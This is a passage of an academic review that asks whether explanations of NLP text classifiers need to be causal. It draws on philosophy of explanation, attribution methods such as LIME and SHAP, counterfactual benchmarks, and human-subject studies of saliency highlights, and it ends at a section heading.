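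Explanations are conversational because a good one depends on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain his behaviour to another person. Participants chose causes they believed the listener hadn't heard about.

Halpern and Pearl made the idea precise with a formal model in which the listener considers several situations possible and an explanation rules some of them out. If the listener knows how a system works but not what happened to it, the explanation supplies a fact. If the listener doesn't know how the system works, the explanation can be a generalisation that describes the system itself. In the two-word model, a reader who sees the text "not bad" and the label "positive" already has all the facts about the input but lacks the general rule that "bad"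 raises the score whenever "not" is present.

### Statistics and causes in philosophy

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether explanations must cite causes. Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument whose premises include a general law and whose conclusion is the event being explained (described in Salmon, 1971). On this view, generalisations can explain events, but only if they are laws. "All the balls in this bag are red" is not a law, since it is true only because of what someone happened to put in the bag.

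Wesley Salmon proposed that an explanation should instead assemble the factors that are statistically relevant to the event. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an event E if

$$P(E \mid A, C) \neq P(E \mid A)$$

Suppose that 20 percent of a class failed an exam. Ten percent of the class were ill that week, and half of the ill students failed. Illness raises the probability of failing from 20 to 50 percent, so it helps to explain why an ill student failed, even though half the ill students passed.

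But relevance holds equally in both directions. Of every 100 students, 10 were ill and 20 failed, including 5 of the ill students. Learning that a student failed therefore raises the probability that they were ill from 10 to 25 percent, but the exam result doesn't explain the illness. Salmon later adopted a causal theory, in which an explanation traces the process that led to the event.

The philosopher James Woodward's causal theory of explanation suits computer models well. Under this theory, C explains E if changing C, while keeping other relevant factors fixed, would change E. The relation can be probabilistic. A drug trial, for instance, establishes a cause by comparing how often treated and untreated patients recover. An explanation can therefore be both statistical and causal, and the first premise is plausible only for statistics that don't show what would happen if something changed.

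Some explanations don't seem to involve causes. In eighteenth-century Königsberg, nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. The reason is mathematical. Such a walk is impossible if more than two areas of land have an odd number of bridges, and all four of the city's did. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) uses this case to show NLP researchers that good explanations can be non-causal. Miller deliberately left non-causal explanations out of the review, so it doesn't compare how well causal and non-causal explanations satisfy people.

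### How the argument entered NLP

Writers on NLP have drawn different lessons from this research. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* draws on Miller's work on how people explain behaviour. People look for causes, but they also attribute beliefs and goals, which is called social attribution. A user who notices that a system always translates "doctor" as a man may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men.

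The paper examines models in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor chooses a label from those words alone. Highlighting the selected words gives a causally accurate account of what the predictor used, but it can still mislead. The selector might choose a label first and encode it in the position of the highlighted words, for example at the start of the text for "positive" and at the end for "negative". Or it might base its choice on "Iran" in a film review but pass on only "disappointed", so the highlight would omit the word that determined the label.

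To see whether the position of the highlights carried such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a model's decisions from the positions alone. For one model on film reviews, it scored 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but it shows that the design doesn't prevent it. Readers would naturally assume that the meaning of the highlighted words had decided the label, so replacing a statistic with a true statement about causes doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model.

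Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, developed this into a general scheme. Folk concepts are the everyday categories people use to make sense of behaviour. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw it off the road. The explanation of the crash includes what the car "thought" (the limit is 50), what made it think so (the debris) and a cause unrelated to its thinking (the bump). Every AI explanation method they examined left out at least one of these parts, and they warn that readers may fill the gap with a wrong guess.

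They count an explanation as successful if the reader's idea of the system is coherent, meaning that further observations don't contradict it. This test is more lenient towards generalisations than the rest of the scheme. If a reader learned an accurate rule for predicting a classifier's outputs, further outputs wouldn't contradict it, even if the reader didn't know what caused those outputs.

Grimsley and colleagues applied Woodward's theory to attention weights. The theory requires "surgical" interventions, which change one factor and hold the others fixed. They argue that this is impossible for attention because the weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute. They conclude that attention can't provide causal explanations. The claim of impossibility seems too strong, because software can overwrite the weights and leave the rest of the network alone, as Jain and Wallace did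 in their experiments. A separate objection is that such combinations of values never occur naturally.

They recommend developing good non-causal explanations where causal ones are out of reach, instead of presenting something else as a cause. This is almost the reverse of the critics' conclusion. They also warn that a false explanation can still make people feel they understand. If so, finding that people prefer causal explanations would be a reason to check those explanations carefully, since a false one might please people just as much.

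Two papers from 2026 restate the objection to attribution. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider a model that decides on loans. They argue that if LIME marks "age" as important, this shows only a potential statistical association, not whether age affects creditworthiness. They regard attributions as, at best, hints for forming hypotheses.

This example combines a question about the world, whether older people repay more reliably, with a question about the model, why it refused a particular applicant. LIME was designed to answer the second. Afroogh and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and they rightly point out that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage people to confuse the two. But attributions may still explain the model even though they don't explain the world.

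Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that lists of important features tell people what influenced a prediction but not why it occurred, and that explanations should instead be narratives that identify causes and effects. Their example is a loan applicant whom a model rates as a good risk. In the SHAP scores, the size of the loan pushes the prediction towards "bad risk" (+0.13), while the applicant's age (−0.12), rented home (−0.04), reason for borrowing (−0.03) and sex (−0.03) push it away. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, age then pulls the assessment back, and the other features build on that shift.

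The narrative is easier to read, but all its information about the model comes from the same five scores. It also describes a sequence that is not in the SHAP results, because Shapley values average over every possible order of the features. One of the paper's measures of narrative quality depends on how often an explanation uses 19 expressions such as "due to" and "as a result", so a text can score better by sounding causal. If readers were more satisfied with the narrative than with the list, that would show that causal language appeals to them, not that they benefit from knowing causes.

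### When a generalisation is what people need

Developers are the clearest example of people for whom a statistic can be enough. In the newsgroup classifier example, LIME highlighted the word "Posting". A developer who learns that nearly all the training examples with this word were in the atheism class needs little further explanation, because developers know that training turns such patterns into predictions. Miller's condition that a causal explanation must accompany the statistic still holds, but experts can supply that explanation themselves. Afroogh and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that attribution methods have largely benefited developers who use them for debugging.

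Developers still need causes at a later stage. The statistic helps them find possible problems such as "Posting", but before cleaning that word out of the data, a sensible developer would delete it from a few posts and see whether the predictions change. This test shows whether a repair is likely to work.

Statistics about training data can also describe what caused a system to learn something, whereas the other balls in the bag did nothing to make this one red. Miller's review includes an imaginary conversation with a system that identifies spiders and insects in pictures. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled as spiders. This statistical generalisation is a good answer because the pattern in the training data caused the system to learn the connection.

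Whether an explanation satisfies people also depends on their expertise and purpose. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of legal explanations by Brem and Rips, in which knowledgeable people were more inclined than others to favor evidence about the outside world over direct statements of what someone believed. Vasilyeva and colleagues, whom Miller cites, gave people different tasks, such as sorting organisms into groups or working out what caused their traits, and found that they preferred the type of explanation that suited their task. Neither study compared statistics with causes, but both make it unlikely that one kind of explanation satisfies everyone.

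The premise is most convincing when someone wants to change or challenge a particular decision. Suppose a filter removes someone's post, and they learn that it removes most posts containing a certain word. That might be useful, but the filter could be reacting to something else those posts share, such as a link. The person needs to know whether the post would have stayed up without the word, and they can't learn that from the frequency alone.

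## Whether word scores are statistics or causes

The critics' second premise, that attribution scores are statistical relations, is true of only some scores. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different questions as one. The newsgroup classifier that seemed to rely on "Posting" shows how the questions differ.

| Question | For the word "Posting" | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What goes together in the data? | 99 percent of the training posts with the word were in the atheism class. | count the posts |
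| What changes the model's output? | Does the classifier answer differently without the word? | delete the word and run the model again |
| What causes the outcome in the world? | Does writing "Posting" make someone an atheist? | study people |

Judea Pearl's notation for causal claims distinguishes the first two questions. P(y | w) is the probability of output y among texts that happen to contain the word w, while P(y | do(w)) is the probability of y when someone puts w into a text, whatever else the text contains. Counting texts is enough to estimate the first, but estimating the second requires an experiment or assumptions that stand in for one.

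Deleting a word and rerunning the model is an unusually well-controlled experiment of this kind. The rest of the text stays the same, and a classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so no hidden factor can account for the difference. When occlusion gives "not" a score of 3 in "not bad", that number is the effect of "not" on the model's score for that text.

LIME runs an experiment and analyzes the results with a statistical tool, regression. It deletes words at random, much as a drug trial picks patients for treatment at random. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to an embedding, and integrated gradients adds up such effects along a path. Reading off attention weights doesn't measure an effect, because it changes nothing.

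Sarpong and Commey are closer to the critics. They say that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data were generated. They are right about the third question, since deleting words from loan applications cannot show who repays. But a gradient depends only on the network and a single text, so it can't be an association between variables in a dataset. Their own survey also describes replacing a missing feature with a reference value as a hard intervention.

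### What a deletion leaves out

Deleting a word compares the text with one that doesn't mention the matter, but people often want to compare it with one that says something different. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal changed. A BERT model's predicted rating rose by 0.89 stars on average when the rewriters removed a complaint about the service, and by 1.42 when they turned the complaint into praise. Deleting "rude" from "rude waiter" can at best estimate the effect of removing the complaint.

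Many properties of a text can't be removed by deleting a single word. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 rewrote a tweet about feminism as if a teenage girl had written it. The new version has "OMG", "like", "totally", "cuz" and a mention of a stepmom. If any one of these were removed, the tweet would still sound like a teenager's.

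Adding up the occlusion scores of the words involved doesn't solve this, because the total can count their joint effects more than once.

Deleting a word also shows that it made a difference without showing how. To find out how, researchers change the network's internal states and observe the effect on its output. Abraham and colleagues warn that, without careful control, these changes can produce states that no real text would cause.

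### Two Shapley values for the same word

Shapley values need a model score for texts in which some words are unknown, and one can average over those words in two ways. Let x be the text, S the set of known words, R the rest, and X a random text from the data:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R)\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first, called interventional, puts the known words into random texts whether or not they fit. The second, called conditional, averages only over texts that contain those words. The two give the same result when words occur independently of one another, but words in real language don't.

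Suppose that two words always occur together, and that half of all texts contain them. The model's score is 1 if the first word is present and 0 otherwise, so it ignores the second. For a text with both words, the averages are:

| Known words | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the first | 1 | 1 |
| the second | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, learning the first word adds 1/2 in either order and learning the second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever word is learned first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each word gets 1/4 when averaged over the two orders.

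Researchers dispute which pair is right. Some favor intervening because the model never uses the second word. If that word were a person's name and an auditor wanted to know whether a filter reacts to it, a score of 1/4 would wrongly indicate that it does. Others favor conditioning because the interventional 1/2 in the third row depends partly on the model's output for texts with the second word but not the first. No such texts exist, so that output may be meaningless. Conditioning avoids such texts, but it requires estimating an average for every combination of known words, which is hard for long texts.

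A second model that reads only the second word gives the same output as the original on every text in the data, so the conditional values are again 1/4 and 1/4. The interventional values, however, change to 0 and 1/2. Conditional values therefore can't show which word a model reads. They are a reasonable measure of the information a word gives about the output, but not of how the model uses that word.

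The critics' premise is thus correct for conditional Shapley values but wrong for the usual practice with text, in which KernelSHAP deletes or masks the words it treats as missing. This practice compares the text with an empty one instead of an average one, and in this example it would give scores of 1 and 0.

### Necessary and sufficient words

A score can measure a word's causal effect without showing whether the word is enough on its own or only has an effect together with other words. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version either match alone would burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both. If the outcome is 1 for a fire and 0 for none, each match has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both versions.

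The same happens with words. One classifier outputs "positive" if a review contains either "superb" or "excellent", while the two-word model requires both "not" and "bad". If the number to explain is 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise, each of these four words gets 1/2, so the explanations for the two reviews look the same.

Halpern and Pearl represent a situation by structural equations, one for each mechanism, so that an intervention can replace one equation and leave the others unchanged. When two matches fall and either is enough to start a fire, asking only whether the fire would have happened without a given match leads to the strange result that neither match is a cause. Their definition also allows changes to other variables. If the second match had not fallen, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first counts as a cause.

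They also distinguish causes from explanations. When the fire needs both matches, naming only one arsonist leaves the listener asking who the accomplice was. By that standard, an explanation of why the two-word model labels "not bad" positive has to name the two words together.

Pearl's probabilities of causation quantify the difference. Necessity is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. "Not" is necessary for the positive label in "not bad" but not sufficient by itself. "Superb" is sufficient, but it isn't necessary in a review that also contains "excellent". Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show that a Shapley value can be read as a feature's average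 contribution to sufficiency, which explains why it can't distinguish the two cases.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word a necessity score and a sufficiency score and apply them to hate-speech detection. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, since just mentioning women is harmless.

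To estimate the scores, they blank out random groups of words, have a language model fill the gaps, and run the classifier on the resulting copies. They estimate necessity from copies in which "women" is among the replaced words, and sufficiency from copies in which it stays while other words change. They decided against using BERT to fill the gaps because it guesses a hidden word correctly about half the time, which would give predictable words low scores however much they mattered.

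The model that fills the gaps learned only from neutral posts. If it had learned from all posts, it might have picked up that "women" often appears in abuse and written something abusive around the word. The classifier would correctly flag the new sentence, and "women" would look sufficient even though the replacement words caused the flag. An association in the data can thus affect an experiment's result through the replacement words.

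The researchers tested classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that each probe one ability. They found that the two scores correspond to different kinds of false alarm. They expected false alarms on harmless sentences such as "We are a group of women" from a classifier that treats identity terms as sufficient, and on "I really can't stand cauliflower" from one that does not treat them as necessary. A single importance score would not distinguish these faults. The estimates are rough, because when a copy has three replaced words, each word gets an equal share of the change.

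### A theorem about ranking causes

Gat and colleagues offer the most formal argument that explanations need causes. Their criterion, order-faithfulness, asks only for the right ranking. Let S(C) be the score that an explanation gives to a change in concept C, such as making a review's tone positive, averaged over possible datasets. Let E(C) be the true average effect of that change on the model's output. The explanation method is order-faithful if

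$$S(C_1) > S(C_2) \iff E(C_1) > E(C_2)$$

The theorem compares non-causal methods with counterfactual ones. A non-causal method is any function of the texts in a dataset, the model's outputs for them and the value of the concept in each text. One example is to subtract the average output for reviews that criticise the food from the average for reviews that praise it. A counterfactual method compares the model's outputs for versions of a text with different values of the concept. Gat and colleagues prove that counterfactual methods are always order-faithful, while every non-causal method fails to be so for some model and some slightly altered source of data.

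The second half of the proof works by hiding a cause. Suppose that changing the tone raises a model's score by 3 on average, changing the topic raises it by 2, and a non-causal method ranks them correctly. Now build a new model that adds 2 whenever the tone has its original value and subtracts 2 whenever some hidden factor is present. In the data, the hidden factor is present exactly when the tone has that value, so the two terms always cancel. The method sees the same data as before and gives the same ranking. But someone who changes the tone and leaves the hidden factor alone removes the +2 and keeps the −2. The effect of tone drops from 3 to 1, below that of topic, and the ranking is wrong. (The printed proof gives the two terms the opposite signs, which would raise the effect of tone. Swapping them repairs it.)

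The first half follows almost directly from a definition. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as a text whose output differs from the true counterfactual's only by an error that averages zero, so the average difference in output must equal the true effect. The guarantee depends on how well the texts are rewritten, and no theorem can show that a particular language model rewrites them without bias.

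LIME falls outside this definition of a non-causal method because it runs the model on altered texts that are not in the dataset. Gat and colleagues list both LIME and SHAP among the methods that intervene. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover LIME either, because removing random words from a review doesn't produce the same review in a different tone. The theorem is a good reason to distrust explanations computed from observed data alone, but it doesn't show whether word scores rank causes correctly.

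### Tests against known effects

If someone has already edited a text to make the change an explanation describes, anyone can check the explanation by running the model on both versions. CEBaB, a dataset built for this purpose, starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Workers edited these to praise, criticize or leave out the food, service, ambience or noise, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and in 99 percent of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Readers also gave each version a star rating, so researchers can distinguish an edit's effect on the model from its effect on people.

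| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Rise in BERT's predicted stars | Rise in readers' stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambience | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Service and ambience affect BERT's predictions considerably more than they affect readers' judgments. A faithful explanation of the model should report 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 better describes how people judge restaurants.

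Most of the concept explanations that Abraham and colleagues tested did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired aspects and subtracts the model's output for one review from its output for the other. On a measure of direction, where 0 is perfect and random guesses score 1.00, the baseline's error for BERT was 0.61. ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values for concepts, scored 1.11. The comparison was uneven because the baseline, unlike ConceptSHAP, was given the change to predict.

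Gat and colleagues later had language models rewrite the reviews, which gave much smaller errors than matching existing reviews. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CEBaB, found the opposite. GPT-4o wrote its nurses' interviews, descriptions of symptoms and job applicants' statements from concept values that a known set of equations had produced. To change an applicant's gender, the researchers reset that value, let the equations update whatever depends on it, such as education, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same persona and outline.

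| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Best matching method in each study | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Order-faithfulness here is the share of comparisons with the right sign. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the rewriting did no better. Toker and colleagues argue that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models edit much as people do, and people wrote that dataset's correct answers. On LIBERTy, the correct answers come from the equations, which the rewriting model never saw. The best matching method had the advantage of training on data those equations produced.

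The researchers also seem to have put the rewriting at a slight disadvantage. In their trial on the applicants' statements, a prompt that held all other concepts fixed scored 0.58, while the prompt they chose for the main tests scored 0.54. That difference is too small to close the gap. A more basic problem is that the benchmark measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through education. Someone who suspects a hiring model of discrimination may want to know what happens when only gender changes, and a minimal edit tests that better.

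*LIBERTy* also shows how much a factor's effect on a model's prediction can differ from its effect on the true label. Changing an applicant's age had an effect of 0.91 on the true label but only 0.36 on GPT-4o's prediction. The researchers think training to reduce bias is the likely reason.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations that language models write about their own answers. It compares how much each concept affects the answer with how often the explanations mention it. A model would score poorly if its explanations often cited an applicant's experience but its answers changed with the applicant's gender.

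CEBaB and *LIBERTy* test explanations of concepts, and neither study ran LIME, SHAP or gradients on individual words. Those methods don't score a change such as making the waiter friendly, so a fair test would first have to turn their word scores into a prediction about the rewritten review.

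## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Proofs and tests on models can't settle the claim that people need causes, because it is a claim about readers. Experiments with readers have measured four things: whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, whether it improves their decisions, whether they read the scores correctly, and whether they like it. An explanation can do well on one of these and fail on another.

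### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new text, an ability researchers call simulatability. In forward simulation, participants study examples with explanations, then predict the model's outputs for new examples. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that text.

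Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year. The students predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Half of the outputs in the test were wrong, so students who gave their own answers instead of predicting the model's would do no better than chance. The table shows how the percentage of correct predictions changed, with the two kinds of test combined.

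| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 |
| Rules (anchors) | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Steps towards a counterfactual | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| A similar example | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| All four together | +3.80 | +0.33 |

None of the changes for text was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for LIME on film reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. LIME's gain on census records was the only significant result in the table (p = 0.014), but with ten comparisons there is about a 13 percent chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. The 10-point gap between text and census records is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly −3 to +23.

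In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its output became negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" changed to "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given a starting value of 0.91 and a weight below 0.04 for each of the three original words, so a student who trusted those numbers would have expected the output to stay positive.

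Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test examples because an explanation can give away the answer. If most of the highlighting on a review is green, a reader can guess "positive" without understanding the model. An earlier study by Treviso and Martins found that people could use attention weights and deletion scores to predict a model's output, but its participants saw an explanation of the same output they had to predict.

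Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator predicts the explained model's output from the text alone, its predictions don't show whether an explanation would help a person.

### Changing the model's output

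Predicting a model's whole output may be too hard for people who have seen only a few examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked participants to edit a text to make the model less confident. They recruited 173 people online, about 25 for each of seven groups. Five groups worked with a BERT classifier that told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 60 percent for people.

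Participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review without changing the stay it described, and could watch the classifier's confidence change as they typed. Highlights showed which words mattered during the 20 training rounds and were removed for the 10 test rounds.

The researchers tried LIME, integrated gradients, and word weights from a linear model they had trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews. One group also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. The figures are percentages.

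| Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Outputs reversed in training | Outputs reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Weights from the imitation model | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same weights and the word lists | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people reverse the model's outputs while the highlights were visible, but not after the highlights were removed. Only the group with the word lists did significantly better in the test, by about 19 percentage points. The result for the imitation model's weights alone is less certain, with an interval from −0.8 to 15.4 points.

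Participants paid attention to LIME's highlights. When they first replaced a word, they chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67 percent of the time, more often than with any other method. LIME failed because their edits to those words had less effect on the classifier than edits guided by the other methods.

Highlights can suggest which words to remove from the review on the screen. The word lists had the advantage of also suggesting words to add, and they applied to every review. In the test, participants could no longer see the lists, but 18 percent of their insertions included a word from them.

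Arora and colleagues also tested a simpler, linear classifier, whose weights were a completely accurate explanation. Even these weights did not improve people's guesses. The paper reports that they helped people lower the classifier's confidence in the test, but the interval for that effect, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero. An accurate explanation can still contain too much to remember. In a study of apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and most reviews contain far more than eight words.

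### Making better decisions

The largest of these experiments on decisions did not use text. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices in New York more accurately. One model had been trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants saw a bar chart of feature scores for each model. A control group saw a placebo explanation, which was the same kind of chart with random numbers.

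People with SHAP scores chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for people given random scores as a placebo. The advantage was 3 points on a dataset with 19 features and 9 points on one with 27. On the 27-feature dataset, people with random scores were right 60.2 percent of the time, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that many just picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. If the study had compared SHAP with guessing, the benefit on that dataset would have appeared to be almost 20 points instead of 9.

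On the same dataset, people who saw the true weights of a simple linear model chose correctly only 46.7 percent of the time, well below the placebo group, which saw random numbers. The groups judged different models, so the explanations may not be the only reason for the gap, but showing people accurate weights evidently doesn't guarantee better decisions.

For text, there is more evidence about how people use a model's advice than about whether they decide well. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) compared highlighted words alone with highlighted words plus a language pattern that a large language model had proposed to explain them. With highlights alone, participants tried to work out why a word such as "Chicago" should matter. When they couldn't, they ignored it or made up a reason with no basis in the model's behaviour. With the patterns, eight participants began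 to reason about how a review was written instead of guessing about single words, and participants became more selective about when to rely on the model. The patterns are conjectures, so a reader may be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong.

### Reading the colours correctly

An explanation can only help people if they read it correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short English reviews with words in different strengths of red. For each review, they asked how important one of the words had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the colours at random, so a word's length or meaning was unrelated to the score its colour represented. If length or meaning affected the answers, people were misreading the display.

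The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly understood the scores. But several irrelevant properties also changed their answers:

- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell.
- **Sentence length:** the same colour received a lower rating in a longer sentence.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than neutral ones.
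- **Neighbouring words:** a word seemed less important when others in the sentence had stronger colours.
- **Experience:** ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly judged which words they themselves would have relied on, which was not the question they were asked. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they found it hard to see why it would matter. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for faults in a model, because the most useful highlights are often on words that shouldn't matter, like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

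Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length was the only irrelevant property with a significant effect in all three studies. Readers may therefore underestimate short words such as "not" and "no", which reverse a sentence's meaning.

Bar charts above the words removed the effect of length, because every bar had the same width. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted errors removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of length in a new way. Neither display corrected most of the other biases. The researchers had no "correct" rating for a given shade of red, so their results show which properties influence readers but not how often readers would misunderstand a model.

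### Accepting false highlights

Readers can also accept highlights unrelated to the model. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) gave 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a sentiment label from RoBERTa and five highlighted words. In five reviews, these were the words with the largest gradients, and in the other five they were chosen at random from the remaining words. Participants said whether the highlighted words strongly supported the label.

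On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the 5 real explanations (80 percent) and 2.59 of the 5 random ones (52 percent). Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a label and some marked words invent a connection between them. If so, participants probably accepted some of the real explanations for the same reason.

The difference between 80 and 52 percent is harder to interpret. The real and random highlights were on different reviews, so some of the difference may come from the reviews themselves. The task also tested plausibility, because participants judged whether the words fitted the label. The classifier could have relied on words that looked random, and a participant who rejected them would have been marked correct despite being wrong about the model.

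### Liking the explanation

Ratings are a poor substitute for tests of understanding. Hase and Bansal asked their students how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7, although it had improved predictions by only one percentage point. Across the counterfactual tests on text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be no relation.

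A likely reason is that a clear explanation of a classifier may give readers an illusion of understanding. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found a similar illusion when they asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered their ratings sharply after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked.

Ratings are still useful for choosing between displays of similar information. In ten comparisons, Boyle and colleagues asked four people who work with AI to pick the most helpful of three attributions for the same output. They chose the version in which another user had grouped the words by hand 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for MExGen and 8 percent for PartitionSHAP, though four people are too few for these percentages to be precise. All three versions were highlights, so these experts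 disliked badly divided text rather than scores as such.

### Written reasons for fake reviews

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result against highlights. In its experiment, 166 online shoppers each saw six product reviews, with two explanations side by side of why a system had labelled the review genuine or fake. One explanation was a short list of written reasons from ChatGPT, and the other was the review with words highlighted by layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants rated the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better).

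| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants' comments partly explain the preference. Many found the highlights arbitrary because nothing connected the marked words with the verdict. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". A few liked highlights for their speed, and several suggested combining the two formats.

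The preference is statistically secure. The analysis treats each person's six ratings as if they came from different people, giving 996 observations, which makes the results look too precise. But even if every participant had given the same rating six times, the interval for understandability would only widen from 1.25–1.38 to about 1.15–1.47. The small number of reviews is a greater limitation, because highlights might have done better with a different set of six.

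Participants' ratings of the six qualities mostly reflected a single overall preference, since satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and help with the decision had one of 0.96. Mental effort was the only clearly separate measure, and the written reasons had their smallest advantage on it. The study didn't test whether either explanation helped people spot fake reviews or predict the system's next verdict.

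More importantly, ChatGPT classified the reviews itself and wrote its own reasons, which were not tied to the classifier that produced the highlights. Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about what makes a review seem fake, such as too much detail or a lack of criticism, and instructed ChatGPT to use such clues. They say the prompt wasn't meant to reproduce a classifier's decision logic. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language.

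There is also no evidence that the reasons explain ChatGPT's own verdicts. The prompt required ChatGPT to give its verdict before its reasons. Language models generate text in order, so the written reasons could not have influenced the verdict, although similar considerations may have done so before the model began to write.

The published example shows how persuasive such reasons can be. A reviewer says that a toy was a Christmas present for a daughter and also that it was a birthday present for a son. According to the explanation, this is a contradiction that makes the story unbelievable, but a parent could easily have bought two. A shopper who finds the explanation convincing has not learned how the classifier works, and may not have learned anything reliable about the review.

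The task also put highlights at a disadvantage, as Naveed and colleagues acknowledge. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, and people judge them by their consistency and tone, which single words don't show. The experiment might have had a different result with film reviews, where words such as "dull" and "superb" indicate the reviewer's opinion by themselves.

### Causal and counterfactual explanations

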